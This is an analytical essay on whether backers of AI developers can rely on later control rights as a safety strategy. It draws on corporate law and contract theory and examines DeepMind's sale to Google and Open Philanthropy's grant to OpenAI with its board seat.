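# Counting on later control of an AI organization as a safety strategy

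## What the strategy is and what it assumes

Some people who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have nonetheless helped the organizations that build it. They gave a developer money, staff, credibility or an entire company, and in return expected a say in its later decisions, which would matter more once its systems were more powerful. The best-known cases involve DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

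Backers of this strategy usually reason that no single donor or researcher can stop the development of AI, and that a few organizations will probably lead it. They therefore see value in having someone who takes the risks seriously in a position to delay a release, replace a chief executive or block a sale. They also assume that such a position is easiest to get early, while the organization still needs help, so they give support now and expect influence later. Most of the strategy's difficulties come from the delay between the support and the influence.

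Donors and investors give money, researchers give their work, and respected people or institutions lend a reputation that helps a young company hire and reassures outsiders. Founders who own a company can agree to its sale. In return, they may get a board seat, a veto over certain decisions, the power to appoint directors, or a place on an advisory body. All of these except the advisory place are control rights, meaning legal powers to decide something in the organization, whereas managers are free to ignore an advisory body. Open Philanthropy (2017), a philanthropic funder, was unusually explicit about this exchange. It gave OpenAI $30 million, took a board seat, and wrote that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

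### Who decides in a company

Many American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the *Directors and Officers* subchapter of the Delaware Code, the board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do, and it decides by a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting. A backer with one of seven seats can therefore argue and ask questions but cannot block a decision, unless the charter (the company's founding document) gives that seat extra votes.

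Stockholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove them with or without cause. Founders can change this by dividing the shares into classes and using the charter to reserve the election of some directors to one class. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause, which makes its control over those seats much more secure.

Directors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the benefit of someone else or of a stated purpose. A director whom a backer puts on the board owes this duty to the company and its stockholders, not to the backer. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors must seek the most long-term value for stockholders. They may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

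A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. A Delaware court first ruled on what this means for directors in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted a financing that would let two existing lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and stockholders sued the directors who approved it. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report that the judge rejected the idea that directors selling control of a PBC must aim only at the best price. The judge also dismissed the suit, because the law protects a PBC director's balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad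 that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. This protects a board that gives up profit for safety, but it also appears to protect a board that gives up safety for profit.

The public also cannot sue over the company's public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant to help. Only stockholders can bring such a case, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, the threshold is $2 billion of stock.

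Some AI organizations have put a body without stockholders above the company. One such body is a nonprofit parent, a nonprofit that can appoint the commercial company's directors. A backer may seek a seat on the nonprofit's board instead of the company's. If the nonprofit is a charity, its directors must serve its stated purpose, and if they do not, the state attorney general, rather than the donors, can normally sue.

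A purpose trust can do the same job. Trustees usually hold property for named people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A Delaware trust may instead serve a declared purpose and have no beneficiaries. An enforcer then holds the trustees to that purpose, and the trust's founding document may make the enforcer the only person with standing to sue, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, an online law library. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust with a special class of shares for electing directors, as its lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

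### Formal and real authority

All of these devices confer formal authority, the right to decide. A person can have that right but very little real authority, which is actual influence over what gets decided. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) traces the difference to information.

Their model has a principal, who could be a board, and an agent, who could be the management. Either may learn which of several possible projects is best. The principal learns this with probability *E*, and then chooses the project she likes most, which is worth *B* to her. If she learns nothing, she accepts whatever the agent proposes, because a project she picked blindly might be much worse. The agent has something to propose with probability *e*, and he proposes what suits him. On average his choice gives her only a fraction α of *B*, where α measures how far their aims agree.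 Before the cost of learning, she can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*

Take a board that is informed a fifth of the time, with managers who are informed nine times out of ten. If α is 0.8, the board gets about 78% of what it wants. If α is 0.3, it gets about 42%. A badly informed board does well when its managers happen to share its aims, but a safety-minded backer wanted the control right mainly for the case where they do not. Raise the board's own chance of being informed to 0.8 and it gets about 85% even with α at 0.3. (This holds the managers' effort fixed. In the model, closer supervision also discourages them from looking for good projects.)

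Managers gain real authority when the principal has too many matters to oversee or too little time before a decision, or when several superiors must agree to intervene. The law does little to correct this, since Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. Aghion and Tirole also show that an agent whose aims differ sharply from the principal's will share less information with her if she can overrule him, so a strong control right can leave its holder worse informed.

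The timing of a control right matters too. If managers need approval before they act, an informed board can refuse. If the board can only step in afterwards, and doing so has drawbacks, it will step in only when the damage outweighs them, and smaller departures from what it wants will go uncorrected. The power to dismiss the chief executive is mostly the second kind.

An uninformed holder of control can still have some power. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the principal accepts proposals she cannot judge because even a project she dislikes is worth something to her. Someone worried about catastrophe does not face those payoffs. Aghion and Tirole mention a variant in which one project would harm the principal. If the agent can supply evidence that she can check, she can withhold approval until he has ruled out the harmful project. A veto over releases could work in roughly this way, provided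 that managers have to ask for approval.

### Why the promise weakens once the support is spent

A backer cannot write down at the start exactly what the developer must do, because nobody can describe the relevant situations years ahead. Their agreement will therefore leave some decisions to someone's later judgment. Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), the main idea of the theory is that where a contract cannot specify what the parties should do, it has to specify who decides.

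*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) illustrates the problem with a power plant built next to a coal mine. The contract requires pure coal but doesn't list every possible impurity. Ten years later, the impurity that matters is ash. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may permit it. The plant's owner can ask to renegotiate, but there is no other mine nearby, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for cleaner coal. This is known as the hold-up problem. A promise to develop AI "safely" is incomplete in the same way, and whoever controls the developer when a question comes up will decide what the promise requires.

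Hold-up is worst when one side commits its resources long before the other and cannot get them back, as Maloney (2003) notes in *Inter-Firm Contracting*. Klein, Crawford and Alchian, in a 1978 paper reprinted in *The Economic Nature of the Firm* (2009), called the possibility of opportunism after such an investment "very real". The backer of an AI organization is usually in this position. The organization has spent the grant, the researchers have trained the models, or the sale has closed. If managers then ask to revise the old terms, the backer has little left to withhold. The managers may be asking in good faith, because new investors may refuse to put in money while the old promise stands.

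In Hart's example, the remedy is for the power plant to buy the mine in advance, so that the plant's owner can order low-ash coal and fire a manager who disobeys. This is the best theoretical case for demanding a control right instead of assurances. But owning the mine is worth little if nobody can replace the manager. This matters a great deal for AI companies, because much of their value lies in people who can resign.

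Ordinary investors face a version of the same problem and often ask for votes or board control. But their contracts tend to give them less control as the company does better, while a backer worried about powerful AI wants the most control if the company succeeds. Hart cites a study of start-up financing by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, in which venture capitalists took full control if the company did badly and gave up most of their control rights if it did very well.

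According to a VoxEU account of Hart's career, an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole turned him away from the theory. Roughly, they argued that parties who cannot describe future events may still foresee what each outcome would be worth to them, and can write a contract around that. The objection is serious as economics but gives a backer little practical help with drafting. Aghion and Tirole also report that when money does not sway the agent, the best contract often amounts to deciding who has authority, even if the parties can describe every project in advance.

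### The five assumptions

A backer who relies on later control is assuming all of the following.

1. The control right survives. It still exists, in a usable form, when the important decision arrives, after new investors, reorganizations and changes to the charter.
2. Its holder is informed. Somebody with the right learns about the problem early enough, and in enough detail, to judge it.
3. The holder is willing to use it. Friendship with the managers, doubt about the evidence, legal duties to others and fear of wrecking the company all count against this.
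4. Using it works. The decision takes effect and sticks, even if staff, investors or business partners resist.
5. The influence is worth the support given for it. That cost includes whatever the backer could have done with the same resources elsewhere and, if the backer thinks faster AI development is dangerous, the harm from speeding it up.

### A simple model

The first four assumptions can each be given a probability, and the fifth compares the result with the cost:

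expected benefit = P(survives) × P(informed) × P(acts) × P(succeeds) × value of success

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. P(acts), for example, is the chance that a holder who knows about the problem and still has the right will use it. The strategy is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the support.

Suppose, to invent an example, that each chance is 0.7. Every step is then more likely than not to go well, yet the product is only about 0.24, and success must be worth more than four times the cost of the support. The requirement changes quickly with the inputs:

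| Chance at each step | Chance that all four go well | Value of success needed, as a multiple of cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 16 |

A single unlikely step can make the whole plan unlikely to succeed. Three chances at 0.9 and one at 0.2 multiply to about 0.15, compared with about 0.24 for four chances at 0.7. A backer who bargains hard over legal wording but neglects access to information may therefore be improving a step that was already likely to succeed while leaving the weakest one unchanged. This doesn't prove that the strategy is bad, since someone who thinks success might prevent a catastrophe could accept a multiple of 16 or far more.

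The model assumes that an occasion to use the right will arise. More importantly, it counts only confrontations and leaves out everyday influence. A director who asks about safety testing at every meeting may change what managers prepare for the next one, and managers may drop a plan because they expect the board to refuse it. Aghion and Tirole similarly point out that counting how often a superior overrules her subordinates understates her authority unless one allows for the proposals they never made. Everyday influence should be counted as a benefit, and it could justify the support even if the right fails in a crisis, but it is very hard for outsiders to check.

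The other large omission is the share of the support that others would have supplied anyway. Suppose a backer spends 10 units of money and believes that the extra growth it pays for does 30 units of harm. The total is 40, so with a probability of 0.7 for each step, success must be worth about 167. If other funders would have paid for 80% of that growth, the backer is responsible for only 6 units of harm. The total falls to 16, and success has to be worth only about 67. But a developer that can easily find the money elsewhere has little reason to grant much control in return.

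## DeepMind's sale to Google and the promised ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do any intellectual task a person can. In January 2014 they sold the company to Google for a reported £400 million, and as part of the deal they asked for a say in how Google would use what they built. The founders thus gave up ownership of the company they hoped to steer, whereas most backers of an AI organization give it money or work.

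DeepMind's founders did not have to sell. Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reports that the company had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. Because he could refuse a deal, he was well placed to ask for control rights, and he asked before he had handed anything over. The early investors, including Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, made a return of about 5,000% and had no further vote.

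### What Google agreed to

The press reported the ethics board within days of the sale, and Hassabis confirmed it about a year later. He told the technology journalist Steven Levy that the board was an independent advisory committee and part of the acquisition agreement. He also said that the terms ruled out military or intelligence use of any DeepMind technology. Hassabis negotiated both terms, but neither side published the clauses, so outsiders have to rely on his account and cannot tell how the clauses defined military use, whether the ban had an end date or who could enforce it.

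A third term would matter far more, but the evidence for it is thinner. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously. One, familiar with the transaction, said that in the year before the acquisition the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it, under the control of an Ethics Board, so that Google could not take it over on its own. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

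If this account is right, the founders had obtained a real control right, while Hassabis had told Levy only of an advisory committee. But the right would take effect only once AGI existed, and Hodson's sources do not explain who would decide that it did. Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI, and models have improved in many steps, so Google could go on releasing stronger systems for years without anyone being able to identify the one that triggered the panel's power. Hart's advice for incomplete contracts was to settle who decides. The Review Agreement apparently did that, but it may have left open when the panel's authority would begin.

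The agreement may also have been hard to enforce. After the sale Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, and a sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors. If only DeepMind was entitled to enforce the agreement, Google controlled the company that would have had to sue Google. Lawyers can avoid this problem, for instance by making the founders parties in their own names. The barristers may well have done so, but Hodson's account does not make clear whether they did.

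### The board's one meeting

For years Google would not name the ethics board's members, and in January 2017 The Guardian was still asking what had happened to the board. In *Supremacy* (2024), a book about DeepMind and OpenAI, the journalist Parmy Olson describes a single meeting, held in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk had invested in DeepMind and was a member of the ethics board. By the end of that year he had co-founded OpenAI as a competitor, which gave Google an obvious reason not to show the board its plans again, whatever Google's executives thought of oversight.

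Google could have replaced Musk and carried on, but the same problem could arise with other overseers. A useful overseer has to understand AI and care a great deal about how it turns out, and in 2015 several people who fit that description were about to fund or found a rival laboratory.

A board that met once is hard to reconcile with Hodson's report, four years later, of a board on which the founders sat. There may have been two bodies, an outside committee that lapsed and an internal panel under the Review Agreement, or a single body whose membership changed. The published accounts do not show which. This uncertainty is one harm of secrecy, because staff, journalists and governments could not press Google to keep a promise whose terms they had never seen.

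In October 2017 DeepMind publicly set up an "ethics and society" unit to study the effects of new technologies, as *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) reports. (Alphabet has been Google's parent company since 2015.) The unit was a research group and had no say over what Google did with DeepMind's systems.

### DeepMind Health

In February 2016 DeepMind opened a health division under Suleyman to build Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. Streams needed hospital records, and Suleyman promised in a public written statement that year that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. He also set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. By the end of 2017 he had agreements with four large National Health Service hospitals.

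On 8 November 2018 Google announced a health division. Five days later, news came that DeepMind Health would become part of it. Hodson learned from freedom of information requests that the partner hospitals had three days' notice, and DeepMind itself seemed to have had little warning. DeepMind answered that no contract had yet moved to Google, that none would move without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use the data for other products merely because Streams had become a Google service. This is a fair defence of the data protection but a weaker one of the promise, since few patients reading Suleyman's words in 2016 would have expected Google to run the service.

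Mike Bracken had already resigned from the panel in December 2017 because, according to several people familiar with the event, he thought it was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, who supervise a company without managing it, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, thought the panel provided more radical governance than Bracken had expected, because its members owed no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

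Huppert has a point, because a panel that can publish may embarrass managers into changing course, while a director who discovers a problem usually has to keep quiet about it. But publicity works best while a decision is still open, and three days is very little time. DeepMind disbanded the panel as the health business moved to Google.

Hodson concluded that the outlying parts of DeepMind were vulnerable to Google, and left open whether the AGI work was too. Suleyman's assurance was a manager's statement about what his employer's owner would do, and he could not hold the owner to it. But the Review Agreement, if Hodson's source described it correctly, was a contract that Google had signed.

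In late March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, made up of eight outsiders who would advise it on AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew, and on 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google dissolved it before it had met. Staff had objected to the council, so the executives weren't dissolving it to escape scrutiny. But they could do so without the members' consent because the members had no right to keep it going.

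### The attempt to become independent

DeepMind's managers were meanwhile negotiating for more independence from Google. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The founders believed that no single company should control such a powerful technology. Google ended the talks in late April 2021, and Hassabis told the staff on a video call.

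Google's reasons for keeping control of DeepMind were largely financial. It owned the company outright and was still funding it. Hodson reports that in 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff, billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, and lost £282 million. Its accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, more than Google had reportedly paid for the company five years earlier. Alphabet's managers would have had trouble justifying to shareholders a plan to keep covering such losses while giving up control of whatever the research produced.

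The founders could not simply leave, because a laboratory losing £477 million a year needs a very rich patron, and a new patron would probably have asked for control as well. In 2013 Hassabis could turn Google down and live off the cash he had, but by 2021 he ran a much larger organization that depended on Google's money and computers. The founders faced the hold-up problem as sellers. They had handed over the company first and asked for better terms afterwards, when the main thing they could still withhold was their own work.

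The founders may have asked for a separate structure because they had come to doubt that the Review Agreement gave them solid control of AGI. They may also have asked because the agreement covered only AGI, while a separate structure would have protected the laboratory's ordinary decisions too, such as what to research and whom to sell to. Either way, they evidently did not think the 2014 terms were enough.

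Hassabis also told the staff in 2021 that an ethics board would review DeepMind's work. According to Singh, most of the board's members were Google executives. The founders had wanted oversight for cases in which Google's interests conflicted with safety, and in those cases most members would be judging their own employer, even if they were well informed and took the risks seriously.

### Merger, weapons and the changes of 2026

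In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that Google was trying to catch up with competitors and hoped to speed up its progress significantly. The merger gave Hassabis authority over far more of Google's AI than before. It also made the old terms harder to apply, because a contract about "DeepMind's technology" is reasonably clear for software written by a separate laboratory in London but much less clear for Gemini, Google's main family of models, which the merged unit develops.

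The limit on military use shows how much this matters. In 2018, after staff protested against a defense contract called Project Maven, Google publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that language in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. In May a group in London began campaigning for a union, which Google declined to recognize voluntarily. Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after months of internal advocacy had failed.

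The Pentagon deal seems to conflict with the term Hassabis described to Levy, which barred the use of DeepMind technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google might argue that the term doesn't cover Gemini, or the parties may have agreed to drop it. Hassabis did not publicly resist the change of policy. He co-wrote the 2025 blog post announcing the new principles, in which he and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in AI development. People can reasonably hold that view, and he may have come to it sincerely as the politics of AI changed over the previous decade. But although he had asked for the ban, staff who objected to the change could no longer count on his support.

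On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Google named no new chief executive. In a memo that Axios quotes, Hassabis told staff that he wanted time to focus on the big picture and to help influence what comes next.

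People disagree about how much changed. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news meant little, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the unit day to day. Pichai said in a memo, carried in a Euronext news report, that the role lets Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. If Peers is right, the August announcement was less dramatic, but Hassabis had also handed over much of his everyday control before anyone outside noticed.

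In 2024 Google moved its research division's Responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to where colleagues build the models, according to its post *Building for our AI future*. In the summer of 2026 it announced that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind for the global affairs organization, which brings the team closer to lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear about access. A separate reporting line can help reviewers, since they no longer answer to the people whose product they might delay. But a team that works for the company's lobbyists faces different pressures,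 and distance from the engineers makes it easier to miss things.

### Who approves a model now

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, before these changes, describes two bodies. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on the long-term risks and opportunities of AGI. It can make recommendations to the board and the managers, but the report mentions no power to stop a release.

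The forum has the better kind of power in Aghion and Tirole's terms because it approves models before release, but it is part of the organization that wants to release them. The council includes directors, who have a legal duty to supervise management, but it only advises, and its members owe their duties to Alphabet. Neither body resembles the panel in Hodson's account, which was meant to keep AGI technology out of Google's sole control. The company's description of its oversight mentions no separate role for DeepMind's founders or an independent ethics board.

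Both answer to Alphabet's board, which answers to Alphabet's shareholders. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the shareholder votes. Final authority over Google's AGI work is therefore roughly where it would have been if the 2014 sale had included no special terms.

### Position instead of contract

The founders' defenders can point out that the founders never planned to rely on formal terms alone. Hodson describes several kinds of influence that Hassabis had in 2019 that didn't depend on a contract. Many researchers felt closer to him and his mission than to Google, and might follow him to a competitor if he left. DeepMind's successes also brought Google favourable publicity while it faced criticism over privacy and false news. Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, cared about AI for its own sake and sympathized with Hassabis.

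For years this seems to have worked. Hodson found that Google interfered little with DeepMind in the five years after the sale. DeepMind stayed in London and pursued its own research agenda with money and computing power that it could hardly have obtained alone. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, about a decade earlier than experts had predicted. In 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A company that funded itself by selling games would have struggled to produce these results. After the merger Hassabis also led Google's main AI effort, which probably gave him more say over decisions than a seat on an ethics board would have.

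Such influence depends on circumstances, however. Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, and the independence talks failed sixteen months later, though there is no direct evidence that his departure led to the failure. Staff loyalty gives Hassabis leverage only as long as the staff would leave together. In 2026 researchers, including Jumper, were leaving one after another for OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because those companies offered shares that might soon be worth a great deal. Such departures weaken DeepMind without giving Hassabis anything to bargain with.

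His own threat to leave was also hard to believe. Hodson estimated the stock he received from the sale at around £100 million, and a source said that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment. Hodson doubted that money moved him much. But he wanted to build AGI and had a better chance of doing so at Google than almost anywhere else, so he had reason to put up with a lot before resigning.

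### The case against the five assumptions

The founders' public protections have held up poorly. The outside board lapsed, and Google now sells Gemini to the military, which the 2014 terms supposedly excluded. The Review Agreement could still be in force, and if it is, it may matter more than the other protections. But a backer should not give much weight to the right it grants, because Google has not acknowledged that right in its account of its own governance, the right depends on an undefined event, and Google's own subsidiary might have to enforce it.

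*Information.* The founders had better information than an outside donor could hope to get. They ran the laboratory and knew what its systems could do long before any board would have. They knew less about Google's corporate plans, as the health transfer suggests. Hassabis may also see less now that he has handed over daily operations, though as chairman and still the company's most famous scientist, he can presumably get answers to most questions.

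The people building AGI would always have found it difficult to decide when to withhold it, because they would have had to stop their own project just as it succeeded, on evidence that would probably be disputed. Hassabis's support for the new weapons policy shows that a person with influence can also change his mind over twelve years. A donor who relied on him to keep Google out of military work would have been relying on his opinions as much as on his power.

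Nobody has publicly tested the formal right, so the evidence of influence over Google comes from attempts at persuasion. The largest attempt, the bid for a separate structure, had the founders' support but ended when Google refused. The 2026 letter had hundreds of signatures but did not reverse the Pentagon deal. Google listened to DeepMind on research, where both wanted much the same thing, but gave way much less when a request would have meant giving up control or losing a major customer.

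Whether the sale was worthwhile depends on what the founders wanted. If they mainly wanted to build AGI with excellent colleagues and shape its scientific uses, they got a great deal in return for the company. If they wanted someone other than Google to be able to refuse when it mattered, there is little public evidence that they got it.

The downside of the sale is harder to estimate, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Google already had a strong AI group, and Facebook had also been interested in buying DeepMind, so refusing to sell would not have kept big companies out of the field. An independent DeepMind would have grown more slowly, which someone worried about the speed of AI development might see as an advantage. But it might also have run short of money within a few years and sought a buyer from a weaker bargaining position than it had in 2013.

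## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and its board seat

Open Philanthropy wanted a say in an organization it had not founded and could not own, whereas DeepMind's founders had tried to keep some control over a company they were selling. Open Philanthropy's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, according to its board profile *Dustin Moskovitz*. In March 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years and could spend it as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

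OpenAI first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed combining general support with a board seat.

### The reasoning

Open Philanthropy was looking for organizations in industry that were advancing the field, employed top researchers, and were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit best, with a more secretive company called Vicarious as a possible third. Google already owned DeepMind, so OpenAI was the obvious place to ask for a board seat.

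Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that studied the risks without building AI. It also distrusted plans that reached more than ten years ahead. It thought a close relationship with a leading laboratory would be useful in many possible futures, while a research project might prepare for only one. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for a position before it knew how it would use it, and it said it was willing to invest a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

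Some of the benefits Open Philanthropy expected didn't depend on Karnofsky swaying the board's decisions. Working with OpenAI would teach its staff about AI research and introduce them to leading researchers. It would also make safety work more respectable, and so a better career.

When OpenAI launched, it stressed that AI should be distributed widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might be a mistake, for example if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected that some might appear. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, it thought that α, the agreement between its aims and the managers', was high, and it wanted a board seat partly in case α fell.

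Open Philanthropy expected general support for OpenAI to be beneficial even without the partnership, but its published reasoning does not discuss whether the money might speed up AI development. For a funder worried about AI risk, this is the biggest gap in that reasoning.

Open Philanthropy disclosed its conflicts of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The advisory work is more troubling than the shared house, because Open Philanthropy based its view of which laboratories were leading largely on its technical advisors' opinions. But it also talked to other laboratories and safety groups, and few people in 2017 understood both AI and its risks well enough to advise anyone. These friendships probably made Karnofsky a better-informed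 director than a stranger would have been, but they may also have made it harder for him to oppose the managers. Daniela Amodei also later worked at OpenAI and held equity in it.

### The size of the grant

The grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but OpenAI did not have that much money on hand. Ruwitch (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* that Musk, OpenAI's best-known backer, donated about $38 million. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total expenses of roughly $32 million.

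Open Philanthropy gave much less to groups that only studied the risks. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches how to make advanced AI safe, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

| What the $30 million is compared with | Amount | The grant in proportion |
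| --- | --- | --- |
| Pledges to OpenAI at its founding | $1 billion | 3% |
| Musk's donations to OpenAI | about $38 million | about 80% |
| OpenAI's estimated spending in 2017 | about $32 million | nearly a full year |
| Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI | $3.75 million | 8 times as much |

The comparison with a year's spending is the most informative of these. One annual payment would have covered almost a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017, which is a lot for an organization that supposedly didn't need the money. Open Philanthropy was still comfortable with its share of the funding, because it generally tried not to supply too much of any organization's budget. This is sensible for a charity that doesn't want grantees to depend on it, but it left Open Philanthropy with less to withhold if OpenAI changed course. By 2019 Microsoft was putting in $1 billion, a hundred times the last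 annual payment.

### Karnofsky on the board

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), careful study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Few outside directors spend that much time with an organization, and the visits should have helped with the information problem that Aghion and Tirole describe.

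Karnofsky's vote briefly carried real weight. After Musk left in February 2018, the board consisted of Karnofsky, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI, 2018). If the board followed the usual majority rule, a proposal needed three of the four votes, so Karnofsky and one ally could have blocked it. But OpenAI was already planning to add directors. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which draws on tax filings and archived web pages, lists eight directors by the end of 2020 and nine by the following May. Karnofsky's seat lost much of its power simply because the board grew.

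There is little public evidence of how Karnofsky used the board seat. A defender of the grant who had looked through messages from the period and talked to Karnofsky said he made room for safety and governance concerns and pressed the other leaders to spend time on them. According to a second-hand report, a colleague at Open Philanthropy believed the seat had led to good changes but could not describe them because of confidentiality agreements. Both accounts are plausible, but they come from people inclined to think well of the grant, and neither includes an example of a decision that the seat changed.

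Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board in 2019 when it created a for-profit arm and accepted investment from Microsoft. These were probably the most important governance decisions of his term, and his votes on them are apparently not public. He may have thought that OpenAI needed investors to remain a leading AI developer, in which case his influence might show in the terms of the deal.

An exchange from 2022 suggests that even an attentive director could miss things. When asked about agreements that barred people leaving OpenAI from criticizing it, Karnofsky replied that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and that he hadn't signed one himself. OpenAI did use such agreements, as journalists later reported. Boards don't usually read employees' exit papers, and the practice may have grown after he left. Still, a director overseeing safety and governance would have wanted to know about agreements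 that discouraged former staff from speaking about safety.

### How the seat passed to Helen Toner

The three-year grant ended in 2020, but Karnofsky stayed on the board until the autumn of 2021. He then resigned, citing a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Loeber found that OpenAI put out no press release and just took his name off its website.

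On 8 September 2021 OpenAI announced a new director, Helen Toner. She worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had earlier advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy while at Open Philanthropy. OpenAI (2021) presented the appointment as its own choice, based on her expertise, and did not mention a seat reserved for a funder. But according to the Wikipedia article *Helen Toner*, Karnofsky had invited her to replace him, and Open Philanthropy had funded the Georgetown center with a grant of $55 million over five years.

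People have disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy still had a right to the seat. Loeber, writing the day after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, assumed Karnofsky's seat was permanent and inferred that he had picked Toner to fill it. A reader replied that the deal had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated her but not forced the board to accept her. Others have doubted that the arrangement ever bound later boards.

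The sceptics are probably right that the grant gave Open Philanthropy no lasting right to a board seat. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that Karnofsky would join the board, but mentioned no right to name his successor or to keep a seat after the grant ended. In a nonprofit without members, the sitting directors normally choose new ones. Karnofsky could recommend someone, and colleagues who respected him could agree. If the sceptics are right, by 2021 he had only a director's personal influence over who succeeded him.

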